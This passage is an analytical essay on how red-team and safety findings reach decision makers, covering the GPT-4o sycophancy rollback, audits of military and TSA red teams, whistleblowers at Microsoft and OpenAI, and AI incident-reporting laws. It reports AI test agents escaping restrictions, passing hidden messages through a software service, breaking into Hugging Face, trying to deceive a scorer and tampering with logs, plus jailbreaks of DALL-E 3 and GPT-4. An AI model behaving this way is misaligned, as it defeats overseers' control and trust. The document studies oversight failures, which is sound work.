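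OpenAI condensed SecureBio's evaluation much further. SecureBio had used standard tests, biological design tasks, exercises with AI agents and manual red-teaming, which the card covers in one paragraph without scores. The dangerous copy generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the leading open-weight model in SecureBio's comparison, but was less reliable than o3. OpenAI then cites its own follow-up tests, which found that two newer open-weight models had caught up with the copy.

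SecureBio's result was unwelcome because it suggested that the release might make more dangerous abilities available to everyone. OpenAI reported the result, but readers can't see how large the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's model was, and the reassurance that follows comes from OpenAI's own tests. The comparison was also harsh on gpt-oss, because SecureBio compared a specially trained copy of it with an unmodified DeepSeek model.

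OpenAI's card includes unfavorable results. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 49% of questions in a test about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini. That result was easier to publish than a dispute over the criteria for High, because poor factual recall didn't threaten the release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had numbers to debate in the gpt-oss review. Four months earlier, it had released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though testers had doubts about it, which they had no numbers to support. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

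OpenAI published its account a week after the release. The company's automated tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch and later called that the wrong decision.

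The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial also measured users' ratings and preferences. A sycophantic model would do well on those measures, so the good result could not rule out the problem the testers had sensed.

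The testers had no comparable measurement to support their doubts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests tracked it. A tester could have measured sycophancy by giving the old and new versions the same 100 bad business plans. If the old version had praised 20 and the new one 45, decision makers would have had a figure to weigh against the user trial.

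OpenAI considered the testers' doubts before it launched the update, so nobody had filtered them out in the sense used here, but it gave them too little weight. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

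The company also promised to change how it approves launches:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on testers' judgement or indirect measurements if necessary, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would explain known limitations when it announced smaller updates. It had not announced this one in advance, and its release notes had said too little.

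The new rules would have helped the email tester. Before them, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. The committee would have seen fourteen false confirmations in sixty trials, but no rule would have required it to act. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI follows the new rules, because an update it decides not to release normally leaves no public trace.

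### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's leaders at least knew about the GPT-4o testers' doubts. In 2026, staff saw AI agents escaping their restrictions weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but some of what they saw did not reach the people in charge of the response.

The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. They found a way round both limits through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software. By leaving files there, they turned it into a message board, and by exploiting a flaw in it they got online. OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions when staff noticed something:

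| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Responders took it offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
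| 19 July | Unusual use of access credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The July repair did not last. Agents got back online early on 8 July and had built a new message board by that afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised what had happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest account of how far the warnings got. An internal team saw the activity in late May, but the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. The 27 June responders had also identified the board, so two groups of staff had information that did not reach those leaders. OpenAI does not say whether anyone more senior knew, and it is still reviewing the process.

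Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. That is fair, but the public record doesn't show that anyone held back the May observation because it was unwelcome. The team may have thought it was a harmless oddity or another department's problem. OpenAI notes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

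Top executives did receive a more general warning in the emails that the House Democrats later cited. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story, adds that employees said the company introduced no extra security measures in response. The story does not connect the emails to the May observation. If both accounts are right, executives had been warned about monitoring in general terms, while staff below them had a concrete example of why it mattered.

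OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the story, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI needs to improve faster.

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitoring software should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also deciding which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

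### Two accounts of the agents' motive

OpenAI and METR, an outside evaluator, published their reports on the incident on the same day. They agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept the results. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

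OpenAI comes closer to METR's explanation in its shorter companion post. It acknowledges that most agents already had the right answer through cheating, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

The reports also emphasize different things about the agents' attempts to cover their tracks. OpenAI says the models "sometimes tried" to erase or alter their records, but that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. METR and Redwood describe "a large project to tamper with the logs". Both descriptions can be true, because a large attempt to tamper with logs can fail.

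These differences could affect what a decision maker does next. A decision maker who thinks the agents were hunting for answers might simply hide the answers better, but the agents already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer. Knowing that, the decision maker would also want to find out whether the same models had been deceptive in other tests that OpenAI relies on when it decides to launch.

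## What auditors found when they traced government red-team findings

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings before the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has traced each warning to see who received it and what they did. US government auditors have done this for some red-team findings on military networks and airport security. They worked from the testers' own records, and some went back to check whether the flaws were still there. The tests did not involve AI, but for the cases they cover, the audits provide the total number of findings, which is needed to calculate what share was acted on and is missing for AI companies.

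They also distinguish findings that never reached anyone able to act on them from findings that did but prompted no action. The flaw goes unrepaired in both cases, but intermediaries filtered out only the first group.

### Findings that never arrived

The most detailed record is *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), an audit by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG). The auditors selected seven missions that military red teams carried out in 2010 and 2011. The selection wasn't random, so the results can't be generalized to the whole department.

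An Air Force red team found 28 problems at an air base in New Mexico and briefed the commander of the base's air wing on all of them. But it left 14 out of its written report because the red team's own commander did not think they were significant enough. One of the omitted findings was that information from the military's secret network was stored on an unclassified network.

The Air Force red team wrote no report on a military headquarters in Kansas because its commander thought a briefing for the chief information officer was enough. The head of the communications branch never learned that the team had found diagrams of the secret network in a shared folder on an unclassified network, and the diagrams were still there when the auditors visited.

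Military rules required red teams to send their reports to several bodies that protect the department's networks, including U.S. Strategic Command. However, the Army red team had agreed not to show its report on a biometric database to anyone outside the organisation it tested, and the Air Force team had made a similar verbal promise. Both teams wanted to keep outsiders from learning about the weaknesses, but that is a poor reason to withhold them from the people defending the same networks. The promises may have made organisations more willing to invite a red team, much as the right to withdraw silently may have helped METR recruit AI companies. They also kept the department from seeing whether the same flaw existed elsewhere.

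Tests can also understate failures before anyone writes a report. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found this problem at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA staff at each airport tested screeners by trying to get weapons and simulated bombs past them, and testers from headquarters repeated some of the tests as a check. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught more of these items in the airports' tests than in the headquarters tests, and the gap was wider than TSA allowed. TSA nevertheless reported the airports' figures to the White House budget office every quarter.

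Screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. GAO saw likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

The auditors did not accuse airport officials of deliberately inflating the results. The manager of the testing programme blamed a lack of resources for the failure to improve the tests. TSA later concluded that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis, and in 2020 it introduced a new system with standard test items and specially trained testers.

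### Findings that arrived but stayed unfixed

DoD OIG also checked whether the organisations had fixed the vulnerabilities the red teams found. The organisations had dealt with 44 of 59, leaving 15 (25%) unresolved. The auditors could not retest one ship because it was at sea.

The 15 failures had mostly mundane causes. Some staff wrongly assumed that a colleague had fixed the problem, while others lacked money or could not find a solution. The air base had tried to train people to hide their identity badges when they left its facilities, but the rule was hard to enforce. Elsewhere, the staff responsible for tracking the flaws had left. Some people did not know about the findings, so not all 15 had reached the right person.

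The Kansas headquarters, which never received a written report, fixed five of its ten vulnerabilities. The auditors found that the other organisations fixed 39 of 49, or 80%. This suggests that written reports help, but the evidence is weak because the Kansas headquarters may have differed in other ways, such as its budget.

Some weapons programmes did much worse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on selected reports on tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials from nine programmes. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution, but a contractor's error had kept it from being carried out. In another case, testers exploited ten flaws that earlier teams had reported.

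One missed update might account for all 19 unfixed flaws, but that would mean nobody had checked that the contractor installed it. These examples come from selected reports, so they don't show what share of known flaws weapons programmes leave unfixed. Some weapons must return to particular locations for updates, so programmes sometimes have good reasons to wait.

TSA headquarters testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a tracking process the agency created in 2015. By September 2018, the process had resolved none of them, although TSA had closed one because an office changed its policy.

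| Status in September 2018 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Closed after a policy change | 1 |
| Repairs under way | 3 |
| An office had taken charge, but repairs had not begun | 2 |
| No office had taken charge for four to seven months | 3 |

The eight open cases had been in the process for four months to two and a half years. TSA officials said that some repairs needed new technology or cooperation among several offices, and that changes in leadership and staff had caused delays. Temporary measures covered some of the vulnerabilities. TSA told the auditors that it had found offices to take charge of the last three cases that September, during the audit, so the auditors' questions may have sped up the assignments.

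These findings had reached TSA's offices, but Congress learned from an audit, which a group of its members had requested in 2016, that they were unresolved. At a 2019 hearing, according to a House record, one of those members complained that TSA had resolved "not one" in four years. That was slightly too harsh, given the policy change, but the frustration was understandable. GAO had already recommended in 2008 that TSA develop a systematic way to evaluate recommendations from its covert tests, and TSA had agreed.

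TSA has since set a 60-day deadline for choosing an office to lead each repair and drawing up a plan. If the office misses later deadlines, the case goes to the agency's leaders. GAO accepted these process improvements and closed its recommendations, but the closure does not show that TSA repaired the remaining eight vulnerabilities.

In a 2020 follow-up audit of red-team findings, the Defense Department's inspector general told U.S. Southern Command to rank the flaws it had not fixed, repair the most dangerous ones immediately and add any it could not fix at once to a plan approved by its commander. A federal oversight website still lists that recommendation as open, though the command may have repaired the flaws without producing the plan. Three other open recommendations call for the Secretary of Defense to make an organisation responsible for the red teams' staffing, training standards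 and tools.

Auditors can have as much trouble as red-teamers getting people to act. In August 2020, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that 459 of the 656 cybersecurity recommendations it had reviewed were still open. Some dated from 2011, but others came from reports less than a year old, and the department had barely had time to start on those.

### Officials who doubted the tests

Some weapons programme officials received the findings but did not believe them. They told GAO the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and National Security Agency officials replied that the extra help made up for limits that real attackers don't face. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years on it.

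One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others could look up default passwords on the internet. The officials' objection does not account for these findings, though it is reasonable for flaws that testers could find only with secret design documents. Some restrictions also made the tests gentler than a real attack. In one case, testers were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system relied on it.

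Other officials were confident in untested systems, citing the security controls they had installed, even though testers routinely defeated such controls. The auditors don't show that any one official both accepted a list of controls as proof of safety and dismissed a successful attack as unrealistic. Their evidence of a double standard therefore falls short of the counterfactual test. The nine programmes were also not a representative sample.

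### The aviation red team before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a small red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its agents tried to get simulated bombs through airport security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, who had joined the team in 1995, accused managers of covering up results that made the airlines look bad, and the government investigated.

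The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblower disclosures, then sent the findings to the President.

| What Dzakovic alleged | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| The FAA grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public | Substantiated |
| Managers deliberately suppressed bad results | Not substantiated |
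| Managers told the team not to return to airports that did especially badly | Not substantiated, because follow-up was other offices' job |
| The team abandoned types of test with high failure rates | No such pattern in the team's records |
| A manager told the team to warn local FAA officials before tests | Confirmed for tests of explosives-detection machines; the manager said it saved money |

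The red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and its written reports reached senior officials at FAA headquarters. Headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines and imposed some fines, but it did not track whether the airlines fixed the problems. It also did not routinely share its letters with the field offices that were supposed to follow up, so local inspectors lacked information they needed.

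Dzakovic told *USA Today* in 2002 that nobody had ever acted to correct the problems his office documented, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The letters and fines show that this was an exaggeration, but headquarters did not routinely tell the team about them, so he may have believed it. Admiral James Loy, then in charge of transport security, made an almost equally broad claim in a press release from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, saying that under the old system headquarters received reports "that were never acted upon".

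One disputed case shows how hard it is to judge whether a result was unwelcome. In Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed all 31 simulated bombs in checked bags, and the FAA then ended the tests early. Dzakovic saw this as part of a cover-up. The inspector general replied that the FAA had expected poor results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better detection equipment. An FAA regional manager also used X-ray images from the tests to train screeners. If that account is right, the failures were useful to the FAA even though they embarrassed the airlines.

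The investigation did not completely rule out suppression. The inspector general concluded that follow-up tests were not part of the team's role, relying mainly on statements from the two managers whom Dzakovic had accused, supported by a document one of them had written. The inspector general then largely did not examine whether the team's return visits to airports were meant to check earlier failures. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel considered the investigation's findings reasonable, but criticised the government for not naming the people responsible for the mismanagement or explaining how it had held them accountable.

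### Cost, ownership or unwelcome news

Unclear ownership is the best-supported explanation across these cases. No office took charge of three of TSA's vulnerabilities for months, and FAA headquarters left follow-up to field offices without giving them the information they needed. Cost also mattered, as when the Kansas headquarters had no money to pay a contractor to monitor what its staff posted online.

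There is less direct evidence that people ignored findings because they were unwelcome. The clearest signs are the agreements to keep red-team reports from other parts of the military and the weapons officials' doubts about the tests, and both have plausible innocent explanations. But auditors learned many of the reasons by asking the people responsible, who would be more willing to cite a tight budget than to admit they were protecting their reputations.

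Unclear ownership can also be a sign of reluctance. An office has little reason to volunteer for an expensive repair that might make it look responsible for the flaw, so an embarrassing test result can go unclaimed even if no one decides to suppress it.

The audits can't show how often this happens because, as with bug bounties, there were few welcome findings for comparison. Auditors could instead compare flaws of similar severity and repair cost, after people who don't know the outcomes rate how embarrassing each flaw would be. If organisations left the more embarrassing flaws open longer, cost would be a poor explanation. The 59 military vulnerabilities are probably too few for this comparison, but a large AI company might have enough findings.

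Such an audit would not have to expose dangerous details. GAO issued a classified report on TSA's covert tests in January 2019 and published a version without the detection rates three months later. The public version still showed how many vulnerabilities TSA had left unresolved and why. By contrast, NIST published nothing from its finished report on the CAMLIS exercise.

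## Other routes by which findings reach decision makers

AI companies rarely face anyone who can demand their records the way government auditors can demand an agency's. A tester whose finding stalls inside a company can take it to a regulator, a board member or the public, usually at some risk to her job or her access. Lawsuits sometimes reveal test results without the tester's help, and new laws require developers to report certain dangers to the government.

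### An engineer writes to regulators

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way past some of the safeguards in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 while testing it on his own initiative. Microsoft used the same model in its image tool, Copilot Designer. According to Jones's *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI himself, and he did.

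On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted the post but says he never received the reasons.

He kept testing and reporting. An internal post about Copilot Designer drew more than 70,000 views, and he met the senior managers responsible for the product. He asked them to withdraw it. When they refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but by his account Microsoft did neither.

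In January 2024 Jones wrote to three members of Congress and Washington's attorney general, and he later met staff of the Senate commerce committee. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to a committee of Microsoft's board, which he gave more than 200 examples of worrying images. One, generated from the prompt "car accident", showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car.

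Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's testing (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". The Commission confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further.

Jones had used those channels and found them poor. The Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees, and it gave no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the team that built it. If so, findings sent to the office never reached the people best placed to act, even if nobody meant to bury them. Jones's own findings did reach senior managers, because he went to see them, so filtering does not explain their refusal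 to withdraw the product.

The deletion of Jones's letter looks more like selective filtering, since Microsoft's lawyers are very unlikely to have objected to a post praising DALL-E 3. But an employer might object to any employee publicly telling a business partner to withdraw its product, even if the evidence was good. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board, and Jones never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter on.

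As with other findings, Jones's letters don't give the total number of prompts, so his two hundred bad images could have come from a thousand prompts or a hundred thousand. OpenAI had also already disclosed in its October 2023 system card that the model tended to sexualise women. It was more useful for a regulator to learn that Microsoft advertised the tool for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." without a prominent warning. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems, which suggests that Microsoft could have reduced them without retraining the model.

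Jones was still a Microsoft employee when he wrote to the regulators. Others may lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe this is why they were dismissed, although the company denies it.

### A tester goes to a board member

Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, got early access in August 2022 to the model that became GPT-4. The only source for what followed is his own account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, which he published just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

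Labenz asked to join the safety review, and OpenAI added him to a red team of about 30 people. He thought only half of them were engaged. He worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. The early model would attempt any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field and gave reasons for each. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

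He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have it under control and a more powerful successor might be too dangerous to release. He also asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for the launch. Staff thanked him for the feedback but would not answer the question.

Friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz talk to the board. The member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer he had consulted then told OpenAI, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside it. When the board member looked into it, staff told her not to trust him. She thanked him, mentioned his reported indiscretions and said she would handle the matter internally from then on.

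He tried to go around the intermediaries, but the board member ended up asking them about him. She could have relied on them less by asking for access to the model and trying ten of his prompts herself. That would have shown her whether he was describing the model accurately, though not how safe the final product would be.

The account is weak evidence that OpenAI filtered findings selectively. A company might remove any tester who discussed a secret model with outsiders, and some of what Labenz had to say was favourable. The board member may also have known about planned safeguards that Labenz was unaware of. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reassured him because its model was less capable than the one he had tested and its protections were much better. He has since said the situation was always better than it had appeared to him as a red-teamer.

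Labenz lost his place on the red team and stayed silent for about a year, partly because he worried about his relationship with OpenAI. He says that during that time the same simple prompt kept getting GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, which means tricking a chosen victim with personalised messages. An agreement made before testing starts can make it less risky for testers to raise concerns. Under its terms with OpenAI, for example, Transluce can take concerns to a board committee.

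### Test results in court

A lawsuit can expose test results that a company never meant to publish. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge settles disputes about those demands. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over social media feeds and the protection of children from predators. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later asked for records about Meta's AI chatbots too.

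Meta objected in October 2025 that the request was "entirely infeasible", with two months left to gather evidence and four until the trial. According to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, though it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

The following February, while the trial was under way, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) made one set of test results public. If Meta held the product back because of the tests, the results reached the company's decision makers and had the intended effect. Developers of similar products could also have learned from the results, but had no way to do so until the news came out. Because the product was unreleased, the results are weaker evidence about the chatbots that children were already using,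 which may have had different safeguards.

Other filings in the case concerned staff warnings rather than red-team results. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, an internal summary from February 2024 recorded Zuckerberg's view that AI companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed but should still block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Nick Clegg, then a senior policy executive, had warned that sexualised conversations could become a main use of the chatbots among teenagers. If the filings are accurate, the concerns reached Meta's leaders, who rejected some of the advice.

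Meta spokesman Andy Stone rejected the allegations and accused the attorney general of relying on selected documents. Whether or not the allegations are true, he had a point about the process, because the state's lawyers want to win and so have a reason to present the worst records and leave out reassuring ones. Meta can show the court any records the state leaves out, but people who follow the case through headlines may never hear of them.

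On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken state law thousands of times, for a total penalty of $375 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Jurors concluded that Meta had knowingly damaged young users' mental health and hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its social media services, so the verdict was not a judgement on the chatbot tests.

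Court disclosure puts little burden on the tester, because lawyers can get the records without her. But it is slow and depends on someone having grounds to sue. A company whose results have been used against it might also test less, or have its lawyers commission the tests to try to keep them confidential. In Dye's model, less testing makes silence easier to excuse, because outsiders have less reason to think that the company holds any evidence.

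### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these companies releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

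SB 53 lets the developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This is stricter than METR's practice in its Frontier Risk Report, where METR marked only the redactions most relevant to its conclusions. But the rule covers the developer's documents, not an evaluator's report, and a summary can omit a finding without any redaction. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

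Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents", which can be any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

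A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm to have happened already, and it excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to bring it out. Most red-team findings therefore don't qualify, including the email assistant's fourteen false confirmations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because OpenAI was testing their hacking but they tried to tamper with the logs without being told to. Lawyers could still argue over whether that attempt showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

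Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it is required to review only developers' reports, so an outside tester's report may go unread.

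The public can't request these reports under California's public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary that combines the incidents. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Unless the office also publishes the number of reports it received, outsiders will again be unable to work out what share of them the summary covers.

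SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* bars developers from punishing employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on what has happened to their reports, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

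Those rules address the problems Jones and Labenz ran into. Jones reported to an inbox without tracking, and Labenz to a board member who knew little about the model. But neither would have qualified for protection, because Labenz was not an employee and Jones did his red-teaming outside his job. The violent or sexualised images Jones found also don't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

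New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, which brought some of the act's main definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In the version before the final changes, the deadline was 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to another firm, Fisher Phillips. A company that takes three weeks to make that determination could meet that deadline but miss California's, which is 15 days from discovery.

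The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to give the office a report on each such model's risks and evaluations, so the office can learn about test results even when no incident has occurred. The public sees less because the code asks signatories to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

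| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | Developers' own summaries; yearly incident information without names |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours in the version before the final changes | Developers' transparency reports |
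| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | Without undue delay | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |

Under all three, the developer still runs or commissions most of the tests and writes the first account of the results. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would change that by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Because the government would pay them, these evaluators would not depend on the company for future work, and they could read a tester's transcripts before a manager condensed them for the launch committee. Any public benefit would depend on what the evaluators could publish. Officials can have their own reasons to withhold a report, as they may have done after the CAMLIS exercise.

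### A shared channel for flaw reports

None of these laws gives a tester a good place to send an ordinary finding such as the false confirmations. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating one and protecting the people who use it. In a summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

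The proposed standard flaw report would name the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags to help reviewers prioritize. For bad outputs, it would also state how often they occur. The email tester could report fourteen failures in sixty trials, a rate of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 35%. A reviewer who saw no failures in three tries would then know that three tries were too few to rule out the flaw.

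Legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its published testing rules. Without this promise, researchers may worry about terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, since systematic testing can look like either. The promise covers only legal action, so it would not have helped Labenz, whom OpenAI removed from a project but did not sue.

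Developers would also run reporting programmes that covered safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report problems anonymously and track whether they had been reproduced and fixed, which an ordinary company email address does not allow. Jones's experience with Microsoft's inbox supports that part of the proposal.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone it affects, including model developers, companies that build products on the models, hosting services and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay. With such a center, a report on DALL-E 3 could have gone to OpenAI and Microsoft at the same time, without an employee of one having to contact the other.

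Someone is more likely to take a report seriously if it goes to several recipients at once than if it passes through them one after another. In the earlier hypothetical example, four intermediaries who each passed on 70% of unwelcome findings let through only 24% of them. If the same four people each received the report directly and independently had a 70% chance of taking it seriously, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. The true figure would be lower for real companies, which are not independent because they share habits of thought and commercial interests. A company that takes the report seriously also can't fix another company's product. But a company that ignored the report would know that its competitors and a government agency had a copy.

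The centre would be an intermediary too. If it rejected 30% of unwelcome reports, at most 70% of them could reach anyone through it. It would therefore need to publish how many reports it received and rejected. It would also need funding that no single developer controlled, for the same reasons that favour paying auditors independently. Some of the proposal's co-authors come from HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, which Longpre and Appel recommend to host reports and which could gain business from the plan. Other co-authors work at Google and Microsoft, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting the plan.

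Curl's experience suggests that overload would be a serious problem. A broad scope would invite far more reports, and AI can fill in a standard form as easily as it can write a fake vulnerability report. The form would at least make reports easier to check. If each report includes the prompts, the system version and a claimed failure rate, software can repeat the trials before a human reads anything, and the centre can merge duplicates that would otherwise reach ten companies separately. People would still have to judge how much a confirmed flaw matters, and those judgements are the easiest to bias.

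A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, particularly since one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Longpre and Appel want the centre to set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws and to handle requests for more time. The centre could also send working prompts only to the developers who need them and give everyone else a general description. The delay needs a firm limit, because a company could otherwise use repeated extensions to keep an embarrassing flaw private indefinitely.

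Companies might respond to stronger disclosure rules by inviting fewer outsiders. That is a real risk for reviews like METR's, which depend on access to unreleased models and internal records. It is a much weaker objection to a shared reporting channel, because anyone who can use a product can test it without an invitation. The email tester could wait three weeks for the launch and repeat her sixty trials from her own account, but by then customers would be relying on the assistant's false confirmations.
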